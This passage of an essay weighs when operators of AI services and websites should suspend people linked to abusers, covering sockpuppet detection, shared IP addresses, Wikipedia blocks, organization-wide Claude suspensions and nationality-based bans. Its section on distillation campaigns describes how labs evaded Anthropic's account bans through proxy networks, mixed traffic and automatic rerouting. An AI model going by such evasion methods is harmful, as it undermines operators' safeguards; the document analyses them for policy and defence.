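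Niverthi and colleagues then trained fairly simple statistical models for three tasks. The first model predicted, at the time of a ban, whether the person would come back. It ranked a random future evader above a random other banned user 78% of the time. The second ranked evaders above harmless newcomers 85% of the time after a new account's first three edits. The third ranked evaders above other malicious users 90% of the time once an account had drawn a complaint. Given an account known to belong to an evader, the system nearly always put the right banned account at or near the top of its candidate list. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if the right account always came first, was 0.97.

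This result was impressive for 2022, but it is much weaker evidence for automatic bans than it may seem. A detector can have a high ranking score but very low precision, as did the detectors of hijacked AI agents that Abbasi and colleagues tested. The test of new accounts had about 57 harmless newcomers for every evader, and a real platform may have far more. The 0.97 figure also covers only accounts already known to belong to evaders, so it doesn't show how often the system would match an innocent newcomer to a banned stranger.

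The data also leave out anyone who came back and behaved well, since Niverthi and colleagues included only new accounts that Wikipedia later banned. Those people broke a rule by returning, but banning them again would prevent little or no further harm.

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, set their system a more realistic task: given the edit comments of one accused account, recognize comments from the same person's other accounts, or sockpuppets. This is hard because the comments are short and often missing. Training on thousands of past investigations helped the system adapt quickly to a new suspect. Precision rose from about 60% to 69%, and the system found 71% of the sockpuppets' comments. More than 30% of the comments it flagged still came from somebody else, even though sockpuppets wrote about a third of the comments in the data.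 Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the method can't replace investigations led by people. They also warn that it could expose users who keep a second account for their own safety, such as those who edit politically contentious articles.

A much higher figure comes from a platform where AI agents post messages. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) flags an agent as a "puppet" if it shows any of four signals: unusually many posts, posts less than a second apart, near-identical text, or posting in the same thread as a large group within five seconds. It flagged 115,232 of the 174,458 agents. The researchers inspected 200 of the flagged agents by hand and confirmed that 94% were puppets.

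The precision is so high largely because puppets made up most of the platform. If 6% of the flags were wrong, about 6,900 agents were flagged by mistake, at least 10% of all genuine agents. Two signals accounted for nearly all the flags, and one of them, posts less than a second apart, shows that a machine is posting but not that it has the same owner as any other machine.

Abusers who use each account only briefly are even harder to catch. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) proposes looking first for signs of manipulation in the overall data, then for accounts that repeatedly appear where it occurs. This can work if the manipulator reuses accounts, but the paper acknowledges that the second step may fail if the identities are disposable or impossible to link.

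### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Together, these accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with Claude. *Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms don't allow competitors to distill Claude.

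Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three wanted Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can serve as a training signal for another model, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

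Anthropic linked the accounts using much the same evidence as fraud systems. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. To work out who was behind them, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to link.

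Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs bought it from proxy services, which resell access to AI models. These services ran large networks of fraudulent accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect.

Other American companies and agencies have made similar claims. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. They described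 the campaigns as the core of the companies' AI development and said they were carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness". Besides using proxies, the Chinese companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and used systems that switched automatically to another route when an AI company blocked one.

Chinese officials rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, and the ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms,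 according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Chen and Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, also complain that the advisory provided no evidence. Some researchers made a similar complaint in July about US claims that Moonshot distilled American models to build its Kimi K3, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

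The Commerce Ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic calls widely used and legitimate, but that doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it has but doesn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check which lab was behind which accounts. The broader claim has some independent support. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

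An operator that can show that one business runs 20,000 fraudulent accounts has sufficient grounds to close them all, and hardly needs to know which lab was the customer. The lab's identity matters a great deal to governments and to any operator that wants to act against a whole company.

### Why banning accounts one at a time failed

Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic ordinary customer could easily reach. The content wasn't necessarily suspicious either. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which plenty of honest users might write. The pattern becomes clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so an operator that judges each account separately has little reason to ban most of them.

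The operator's bans don't shrink the network much, because the service can open new accounts to replace the banned ones. The number of accounts running at any time is roughly the number opened per day multiplied by how many days each one lasts. A proxy service that opens 500 a day, each lasting 40 days, will have about 20,000. If the operator cuts that lifetime to 20 days, the service can get back to 20,000 by opening 1,000 a day. To shrink the network further, the operator has to make new accounts more expensive or remove thousands at once, before the service can replace them.

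Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes fraudsters used most often. It also built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, and classifiers that recognize patterns of distillation, including attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for legitimate customers.

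The tighter checks also affect honest students and startups, but an extra form is a small burden. Sharing indicators is riskier for innocent people. If Anthropic mistakenly links someone to a proxy network and shares the indicator, that person could lose access to several companies' models. Companies that receive an indicator should treat it as a reason to look more closely, and ban only on evidence of their own.

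The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Both signals would presumably catch some distillers, but they also fit a programmer with a new subscription and a deadline. Neither signal is evidence of who controls the account, so either one alone is weak grounds for adding someone to a network.

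### The proxies' innocent customers

The proxy service controls all the accounts, so the links between them are correct. But it mixed ordinary customers' requests with the labs', and the people behind those requests don't share a controller. A developer who bought cheap access to write a website could have used the same account on the same afternoon as a lab that was copying Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how many ordinary customers there were or what happened to them.

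Mixing distillation requests with ordinary traffic works much like relation camouflage. Suppose 30% of an account's requests are for distillation and the rest come from ordinary customers. An operator that averages over the whole account will find it mostly normal, and one that bans it will cut off the ordinary customers too. An operator that could separate the requests might refuse only the suspicious ones. But the proxy service has a strong incentive to prevent this, and the US agencies report that some intermediaries automatically disguise information about who sent a request. OpenAI's safety identifiers, which let it suspend one user instead of an entire organization, work only if the intermediary is honest.

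Closing the whole network is still right when the evidence of common control is strong. Customers lose access they may have paid for in good faith, but they bought it from a business that had no right to sell it, and their claim to a refund is mainly against that business. The 299 colleagues in the invented software company had a much better claim to keep their access, because their employer had bought it legitimately. Keeping the network open to protect its honest customers would also give every proxy service a reason to recruit honest customers.

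This doesn't justify following the customers any further. Some of them may have legitimate accounts of their own, which the operator could find through a shared card or device. Using a proxy is some evidence of breaking the rules but very little evidence of distilling a model, since the service took on unrelated customers because they were doing something else. A score that spreads automatically from the banned accounts wouldn't reflect that difference. The operator can prevent this by not extending the score beyond the proxy service and by judging the customers' own accounts on the activity in them.

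The US agencies' most troubling recommendation for these customers is that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the data they collect less useful. A customer who is banned knows it and can complain or go elsewhere, but one who receives a slightly worse answer may put it into a program or a report without knowing that anything is wrong. Distillers are more likely to notice because, according to the advisory, they already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such defenses. Altering responses could therefore harm an innocent customer more than a ban would, so it should require at least as much evidence.

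## Should people lose access because they share a network or an employer with an abuser?

Most people who share a network address with an abuser don't know they share it and never chose to, unlike the proxy services' ordinary customers, who at least chose where to buy their access. Employees seldom see what their colleagues ask an AI model. In both situations, the operator can be right that people are connected but have evidence against only one of them.

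### Thousands of people behind one address

An IP address is a number used to route replies back to the device that sent a request. IPv4, the older addressing system that much of the internet still uses, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and demand exceeded that number years ago. Home routers let several devices share one public address through *network address translation*. The router gives each phone and laptop a private address, sends all their traffic from the public one, and tracks which device should get each reply.

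Many internet providers now use *carrier-grade network address translation*, or CGNAT, which combines the traffic of many home routers under one public address. Hundreds or even thousands of subscribers may share that address, and it is the only one a website or an AI service can see. The long-term remedy is IPv6, a newer system with vastly more addresses, but the switch has been slow.

In October 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, published *One IP address, many users*, a study by Giotsas and Fayed of how this sharing affects users. A web request doesn't show whether its sender is behind CGNAT, so they first had to classify a set of addresses by other means. They used more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world to trace the route from each device to its own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for CGNAT, the device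 was probably behind it. They also searched public address records for words such as "cgnat", and collected VPN and proxy addresses from directories and by subscribing to the services. This gave them more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and close to 900,000 addresses that belonged to single subscribers.

They then trained a classifier to tell the three types apart by their traffic. The most useful clue was how varied the traffic was, because a thousand subscribers use different browsers and visit unrelated sites, while a machine that scans the web may send many requests that all look alike. The classifier also used data on the 256 neighboring addresses, because providers usually set aside whole blocks for CGNAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered. It correctly classified about 98% of the addresses in a test set, and its main error was to mislabel VPN and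 proxy addresses as CGNAT.

Giotsas and Fayed compared CGNAT addresses with others using Cloudflare's scores, which estimate how likely each request is to come from a bot. Bots made 4.8% of requests at the median CGNAT address and 4.7% at the median of the other addresses. The mean was 7% for CGNAT addresses and 13.1% for the others, some of which carried only bot traffic. Yet the websites that use Cloudflare, which set their own rules, limited the request rate of CGNAT addresses three times as often. Bot traffic is only a rough measure of abuse, since search engines also use bots and an abuser may be a person, but these figures don't suggest that people behind CGNAT deserved the extra restrictions.

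Rate limits probably affect shared addresses more because those addresses send more requests. *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a July 2025 talk by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, reports that CGNAT addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. A rule that allows each address 100 requests a minute treats a thousand people sharing an address as one person. Multiplying the averages suggests that a CGNAT address also sends about eight or nine times as many *bot* requests as another address. Shared addresses will therefore look worse than others to an operator that counts bad requests per address, but slightly better to one that calculates the share of requests that are bad.

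### How many neighbors are too many?

The case for acting against a user weakens quickly as more people share an address. In *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting*, Miller (2025) told other network operators that outside services had suddenly begun to flag some of his company's addresses, most of which had between 32 and 256 customers each. If one of 32 customers is hostile, the chance that any given one is the abuser is about 3%, which is enough to justify an extra check under the invented costs used earlier. With 256 customers, the chance falls to 0.4%, which is too low. A ban for ordinary abuse required more than 50%, so it would not be justified even if only two people shared the address.

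Counting people can be misleading during an attack, though. If the hostile customer sends 500 requests a minute and everyone else behind the address sends a total of 10, 98% of the requests are hostile. Slowing the address down for ten minutes would mostly affect hostile traffic, although it would slow the neighbors too. If the operator kept the restriction for a week after the attack, it might affect only the neighbors.

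The best argument for acting on an IP address is that it is fast and takes few resources, and that an operator may have little other information about visitors who haven't logged in. An AI service that requires a login can usually act on the account instead and use the address only as one weak signal among several.

### Who bears the burden

The share of addresses that are CGNAT is highest in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and African providers also put more people behind each one. Brazil, India and the United States have the most CGNAT addresses in total. Giotsas and Fayed trace the imbalance to the early internet, when organizations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses, leaving far fewer for regions that came online later.

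A second study, *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues (including Fayed), casts some doubt on that explanation. It examined one day of Cloudflare's traffic in February 2025, from about 196 million addresses, after filtering out bots. Just 5% of the addresses sent 55% of the requests. That share of requests was 57% in the United States and 83% in Zimbabwe, and in Seychelles a single address sent 84% of requests. Four of the five countries with the most concentrated traffic were in sub-Saharan Africa.

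But the number of addresses a country had per person predicted this concentration poorly. The dominance of a single provider didn't explain it either, since one company carried more than 99% of the traffic in both Syria and Cuba, where requests were spread unusually evenly. Habib and colleagues suspect that much depends on technical decisions by individual providers. If so, an operator can't tell which users are exposed from their country alone and has to measure address sharing directly, as Cloudflare did. It would also mean that a subscriber in Harare could face restrictions because of how a telephone company arranged its equipment, even if the AI service never considered Zimbabwe.

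### When the address moves on

A blocklist is a list of IP addresses that someone has caught sending spam or attacks. Other operators use it to decide whom to block, so one website's decision can spread to many others. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, monitored 151 public blocklists for 83 days and searched them for addresses with more than one user. To find addresses that people shared at the same time, they crawled the file-sharing network BitTorrent for addresses from which at least two users answered at once. To find addresses that passed from one person to the next, they used the logs of measurement devices whose addresses changed about once a day.

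About 60% of the lists contained at least one address that more than one person used at the same time, and about 53% contained at least one that passed from one user to another. The researchers detected as many as 78 people behind one listed address, and some addresses stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer monitoring period, but these were extreme cases. They found only two users for more than two thirds of the shared addresses, and shared addresses made up little more than 1% of the 2.2 million on the lists. All of these figures are minimums because the method misses anyone who doesn't use BitTorrent.

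The lists dropped frequently reassigned addresses after three days on average. If an address gets a new holder every day, even a three-day block restricts the abuser for one day and strangers for the other two, while the abuser moves to a new address that isn't on any list.

Many network operators know about these problems. Of 65 whom Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed, 59% used blocklists to block traffic directly. Only 34 answered the questions about reused addresses. Of those, 76% thought reassignment made the lists inaccurate, and 56% thought CGNAT did. The researchers still favor using the lists, with a response that depends on the threat. Against a flood of traffic that could take a service offline, they would block shared addresses despite the collateral damage. Against spam, they suggest *greylisting*, which makes an unfamiliar sender try again later.

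### Wikipedia's experience with blocking ranges

Wikipedia has long let people edit without registering, so its volunteers have had to work out in detail when to block an IP address. Under its blocking policy, blocks are meant to prevent damage, not to punish. Administrators should check who else uses a range of addresses before blocking it. Innocent editors in a blocked range can get an exemption, and blocks on shared addresses are typically shorter than blocks on accounts for similar conduct.

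Wikipedia's non-binding essay on blocking IP addresses gives more specific advice. Most blocks on an address should last no more than a few hours, because the vandal will probably have moved on by then. Range blocks are an absolute last resort, because a single one can cover 65,536 IPv4 addresses. Administrators can also choose a narrower restriction, such as blocking only people without accounts, or preventing new accounts while letting existing editors keep editing.

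These rules haven't protected everyone. *Proxy blocks* (2022), a series of posts about the Wikimedia projects, describes the effect on Ghana and Nigeria, where most internet providers use CGNAT. Some proxy services route their customers' traffic through other people's home connections. If one subscriber joins such a service, the address they share with their neighbors becomes a proxy, and Wikipedia's policy allows administrators to block open proxies on sight. An earlier part of the series explains that one person can get an address blocked for hundreds this way, often including people with accounts.

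The exemption process was slow and confusing. Newcomers caught in a block that covered all Wikimedia projects had to email the stewards, a group of 38 volunteers with a significant backlog, and some then had to make three separate requests. People who attended events meant to recruit editors could find that they weren't able to edit. Administrators who block an address belonging to the US Senate or the British Parliament have to notify the Wikimedia Foundation immediately, for public relations reasons. The list of addresses that require this notice includes no African mobile networks, though a block on one could affect far more people.

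*Proxy blocks* found hardly any data on either the abuse that came through home connections or the harm to innocent editors, so it is hard to say whether the blocks were worthwhile overall. In April 2022, after complaints, the stewards stopped copying one automated program's proxy blocks to all the projects.

Wikimedia has since begun giving unregistered editors temporary accounts, so that an administrator can block one person's account instead of an IP address. It started with small wikis and extended the accounts to larger ones in June 2025. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* compares the 30 days before and after the change on a group of large wikis. The share of blocks that fell on IP addresses dropped from 46.3% to 20.4%. It had also dropped between the same periods in 2019, 2023 and 2024, but only by three to five percentage points. The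 total number of blocks didn't change significantly, nor did the share of unregistered editors' changes that others undid, so vandalism apparently didn't surge. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* repeated the comparison for the English and Spanish Wikipedias and two other projects, and found a similar shift away from IP blocks.

The periods were short, and nobody counted how many innocent people the change spared. Blocking an account can still affect people who share its address, because Wikipedia's software has a standard option that automatically blocks the address the account last used. Even so, this is good evidence that an operator can rely much less on shared addresses without losing control of abuse, if it has something more precise to act on.

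### How OpenAI suspends an organization

For a business customer, the more precise thing is the safety identifier, and OpenAI's documentation shows how much can depend on it.

OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends requests above a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model. Managers at the invented software company would have about a week to find out which of their 300 employees had asked for the attack code.

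Cybersecurity suspensions work differently. As of November 2026, OpenAI describes them as temporary, and an organization that wants access back before "the 7-day period ends" can contact support. The seven days here seem to be the length of the suspension, not the time allowed for fixing the problem. OpenAI promises human review and warnings when it suspends a single user but doesn't mention them for a whole organization, so it is unclear whether the 299 innocent colleagues would get any notice. Suspending an organization harms more people, so it should have at least as many safeguards as suspending one user.

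An application makes the identifier by scrambling, or *hashing*, a username or email address. For people who haven't logged in, it can send a code for the session instead. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an intermediary service that forwards these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and keeps the same code if a request has to switch providers.

The codes let OpenAI restrict one person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the codes but doesn't require them, and they have several weaknesses:

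- In June 2026, OpenAI could not unblock an individual identifier. A wrongly blocked employee would have been stuck unless the employer issued a new code, which is also what a dishonest application would do for a real abuser. The newer cybersecurity rules describe the restriction on a single user as temporary, so this problem may now be smaller.
- A blocked person can get a new identifier by opening a new account. A code based on a session is weaker still, since starting a new session may be enough to replace it.
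- The codes don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's different interfaces. A company that adds them to its text assistant but forgets its voice assistant has protected only some of its users.

Habib and colleagues observe that, on the internet in general, more precise identifiers prevent collateral damage but may expose the people they identify. Hashing an email address hides it from casual view, but someone with a list of addresses could hash them the same way and look for matches. Most employees would probably still prefer a hashed identifier to losing a work tool because of a colleague's conduct, but someone asking a chatbot about an illness might not.

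### Two suspensions in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, Pato Molina, the chief technology officer of the Argentine financial technology company Belo, complained on X that Anthropic had cut off more than 60 of Belo's Claude accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes Anthropic's notice, which said that automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy, and that staff had reviewed them before Anthropic revoked access. The notice didn't identify the rule Belo had allegedly broken, and it directed the company to an online appeal form. More than 60 people lost a work tool, along with its integrations and their conversation histories.

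Belo got its access back after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). By then Molina's post had attracted wide attention, and it is unclear whether Anthropic would have acted as quickly without that attention. Molina wrote that the suspension was "apparently" a false positive. The OECD's database of AI incidents presents the mistake as fact in *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, but AI generated that text. If Molina is right, the human review mentioned in the notice missed the error.

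The following Monday, employees of an agricultural technology company woke up to emails saying that their Claude accounts had been suspended. The only account of this comes from one of them, alpinisme (2026), in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post on the forum Hacker News. The post first said that about 70 users were affected, which alpinisme later corrected to 110. Each email was addressed to one person and invited that person to appeal, so alpinisme assumed the ban was individual and tried to remember what could have caused it. The employees realized that everybody had received an email only when they talked to each other. Anthropic had not warned the company's administrators, and a day and a half later it had not answered their appeal.

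The company also had a separate account, with the same administrators, for using Claude through its own software. That account kept working and the company received a renewal bill for it, though the administrators could no longer log in to see its usage. If alpinisme describes this correctly, the suspension was too wide, because it cut off 110 people, and too narrow, because a hostile employee with access to the other account's keys could have kept using Claude.

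No one has published a cause for either suspension, and it isn't clear whether a single employee triggered one or whether anyone at either company did anything wrong. The agricultural company could only guess whether conversations about fertilizer or satellite navigation had looked suspicious. The two cases show how disruptive an organization-wide suspension can be, but not whether Anthropic was punishing many people for one person's conduct, responding to signals from many accounts, or making a mistake.

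### Does punishing the group make it police itself?

There is a serious argument for holding an organization responsible. An employer knows who its employees are, can read the logs of its own software, and can discipline or dismiss someone, while the operator can do none of this. The threat of losing all access gives the organization a reason to help. Without that threat, an application that makes money from abusive customers might accept having their identifiers blocked one at a time, as long as it could keep signing up new customers.

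Wikipedia uses a gentler version of this idea. Its essay on blocking encourages organizations to deal with disruption by their own users, and lists several whose response teams have proved willing to help, including British Telecommunications and the University of Adelaide. It advises administrators to contact those teams before imposing more than a short block, and to be generous about unblocking organizations that cooperate.

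But the argument depends on the organization being able to make suspensions less likely. Suppose a suspension would cost the software company $100,000, and each year there is a 2% chance that an employee's abuse will cause one. If closer supervision would reduce that chance to 1%, it would save the company an average of $1,000 a year, so the company has no financial reason to spend more than that on supervision. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance each year of a suspension by mistake. That costs the company another $5,000 a year on average, but it gives the company no more reason to supervise, because supervision doesn't prevent these mistakes.

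If the company is warned that it will lose $100,000 next week unless it finds the person responsible, it has a reason to spend far more than $1,000 on the search. The warning also gives innocent employees a good chance of never being suspended. So the process that OpenAI describes for GPT-5, with a warning and usually a week to respond, should produce more self-policing than a sudden suspension, with much less harm to bystanders. The company still needs to know roughly which requests caused the problem. If the notice doesn't specify a rule, a cautious employer may forbid anything that sounds alarming, including questions about fertilizer.

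Most people who lose access because of someone else's abuse can't police anyone. An ordinary employee has no authority over colleagues and can't read their conversations, and few people would want a workplace where employees had those powers. Collective liability also lets one person cut off a whole company. As alpinisme points out, a disgruntled employee could do this by deliberately breaking the rules, and an incompetent intern could do it by accident. In the invented case, a thief with one stolen login could cut off 300 people.

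The argument is weaker still for a shared network address. The subscribers don't know who their fellow users are, and the penalty affects the internet provider only if customers complain or leave. A provider may also find it easier to change addresses than to look for the abuser. When outside services flagged Miller's addresses, the company sped up a move to different ones. Another participant in the discussion suggested that some customers might have joined a proxy service, perhaps without realizing it. Changing addresses would not remove them from that service.

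An operator has good grounds to suspend a whole organization if the organization exists to carry out abuse, or if it received a clear warning, could have found the person responsible and did nothing. Otherwise, the operator should act first against the user it can identify. If it can't identify one because the organization sends no safety identifiers, it can require them for continued access.

Some requests, such as those from someone close to building a weapon, are too dangerous to keep answering for a week while the operator waits for an employer to respond to a notice. The operator can instead immediately stop answering requests on that subject from the entire organization and leave the rest of its access alone. The software company's 299 other employees could then keep writing code while the operator and their employer worked out who had sent the requests.

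## Should nationality or another personal trait count as grounds for suspicion?

An operator can warn an employer and expect it to look for the person responsible, but no one is in charge of all the people who share a nationality. In October 2026, people with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had suspended them because of their nationality.

### The Russian passport reports

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram. The users said Claude had required them to verify their identity through Persona, an outside company that collects a photo of an identity document and a face scan. They said they lost access immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. Anthropic had charged them for a subscription two days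 earlier. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia.

A user in Georgia posted Anthropic's notice, which was worded much like the one Belo received in April and also didn't identify the rule the user had allegedly broken. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) adds that nobody has independently confirmed that the message is authentic or that nationality alone caused the bans.

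Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. Two weeks later, it had still released no totals for identity checks or account closures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Anthropic's policy lists supported regions without mentioning citizenship. Some users said they passed the check with a Chinese passport, although China is also unsupported. Another user passed on October 31 but lost the account after a second check on November 12. Anthropic therefore doesn't seem to ban everyone with a passport from an unsupported country, at least not consistently. It could still have a stricter rule for Russians.

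A ban after an identity check can have more ordinary explanations. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists four reasons a ban might follow a check: repeated policy violations, opening the account from an unsupported location, breaking the terms of service, and being under 18. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to Auckland could have broken the location rule without realizing it.

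Anthropic also doesn't check a random sample of users. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that when the checks began in April, a spokesperson said they applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse. If Anthropic already suspected these users, it might have banned some of them whatever passport they showed. And people who pass a check have little reason to post about it.

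Anthropic could test the accusation that it bans Russians for their nationality by comparing people in the same country whom it checked for the same reason. If it banned Russians in New Zealand much more often than Australians there with similar account histories, nationality would be the likely cause. Outsiders can't make this comparison, so the complaints justify asking Anthropic for an explanation but don't show that the accusation is true.

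### Where the published rules draw the line

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* allow people to use Claude only in supported regions, which don't include Russia or China. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the restriction to any organization, wherever it operates, that companies from unsupported regions control, including through direct or indirect ownership of more than 50%.

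In November 2026, Russian media reported a new Claude ban for employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) notes that the list of regions hadn't changed since May and that the rule dated from the year before. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) describes the change as a clarification and says that the bar on companies applies whatever their employees' citizenship or location. Unlike a ban on Russians, the bar on companies therefore depends on a person's employer rather than their nationality.

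| Person | Access under the published rules |
|---|---|
| A Russian citizen in Moscow | No, because of the location |
| A New Zealand citizen visiting Moscow | No, for the same reason |
| A Russian citizen in Auckland who works for a local firm | Yes |
| A New Zealand citizen in Auckland who works for a firm registered in Russia | No, as Meduza explains the rules |
| An employee of a Singapore firm that a Chinese company owns 60% of | Not through the firm |

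It is unclear whether the rule on employees extends to a private account that someone pays for and uses only at home.

Anthropic bases the ownership rule on the power that governments have over companies. A company controlled by an authoritarian state may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever it operates and whatever its staff prefer. Anthropic also fears that such companies could use Claude to serve foreign militaries or distill it to build competing models. An executive expected the rule to cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

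Anthropic's regional restrictions have also been hard to enforce. In July 2026, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* relayed a Financial Times report that several Chinese companies had used workarounds to reach Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* reports that, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, about 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. That figure covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how much revenue came from unsupported regions. Still, the difficulty of enforcing such restrictions gives an operator an obvious reason to ask for passports.

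### Ineligible or suspected

A rule about who may use a service is different from a judgment that somebody is dangerous. A company that doesn't sell in Russia isn't accusing any Russian of anything. Sometimes a government imposes the rule on the operator. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block two of its models for all foreign nationals, DW reported at the time.

Eligibility rules and suspicion also call for different evidence. Under an eligibility rule, good conduct doesn't matter, and a person the operator excludes by mistake only has to show where they live or who owns their company. When an operator suspects someone, good conduct should count for a great deal, but clearing their name is much harder because no document can prove that they won't misuse a chatbot.

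Eligibility rules still need reasons, and those reasons may not cover everyone the operator wants to exclude. Anthropic's argument about legal pressure applies to a company in Moscow and its subsidiary in Cyprus, but much less clearly to a programmer who left Moscow for Auckland. Emigrants can still face pressure. China's 2017 intelligence law, for instance, obliges citizens as well as organizations to support intelligence work, and a government can threaten an emigrant's relatives. But a state that wants to distill a model needs thousands of accounts or a company's resources, and an ordinary emigrant has one subscription. If governments did pressure emigrants to misuse their accounts, the operator might also detect the misuse in their requests.

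The best argument for looking at passports is that they are evidence of location. Suppose 1,000 people with Russian passports connect from addresses in supported countries, but 700 of them are in Russia and use a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. The other 300 have emigrated. An operator that banned all 1,000 would be right about 70% of them, which passes the 50% threshold for a ban in the earlier table of invented costs, but it would also produce 300 collateral false positives. The operator could avoid most of these by asking for a visa, a residence permit or a local bank card before deciding. Even the 700 have broken only a rule about where they may use the service, and most of them are presumably no more likely than anyone else to attack a hospital.

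The difference between suspicion and eligibility matters more now that Anthropic has changed its enforcement wording. Until November 2026, its policy described what Anthropic might do if it *learned* that a user had broken the rules. It now describes what Anthropic may do if it *suspects* that a user may have broken them (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The new version also adds warnings and limits as possible responses, which makes a graduated response easier. But it doesn't specify how strong the suspicion has to be or what may count toward it.

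### Why an accurate statistic can seem insufficient

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a fact about a group can justify a judgment about one member. L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) contains a standard example. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There are no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. The chance that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, and a civil court normally has to find only that a claim is more likely true than false. So the organizers could apparently win a suit against any spectator, or against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

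Most people think a court should refuse to hold a random spectator liable, although nothing is wrong with the statistic. Even if 900 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence, many people would still hesitate, yet they would accept the word of a guard who is right 90% of the time.

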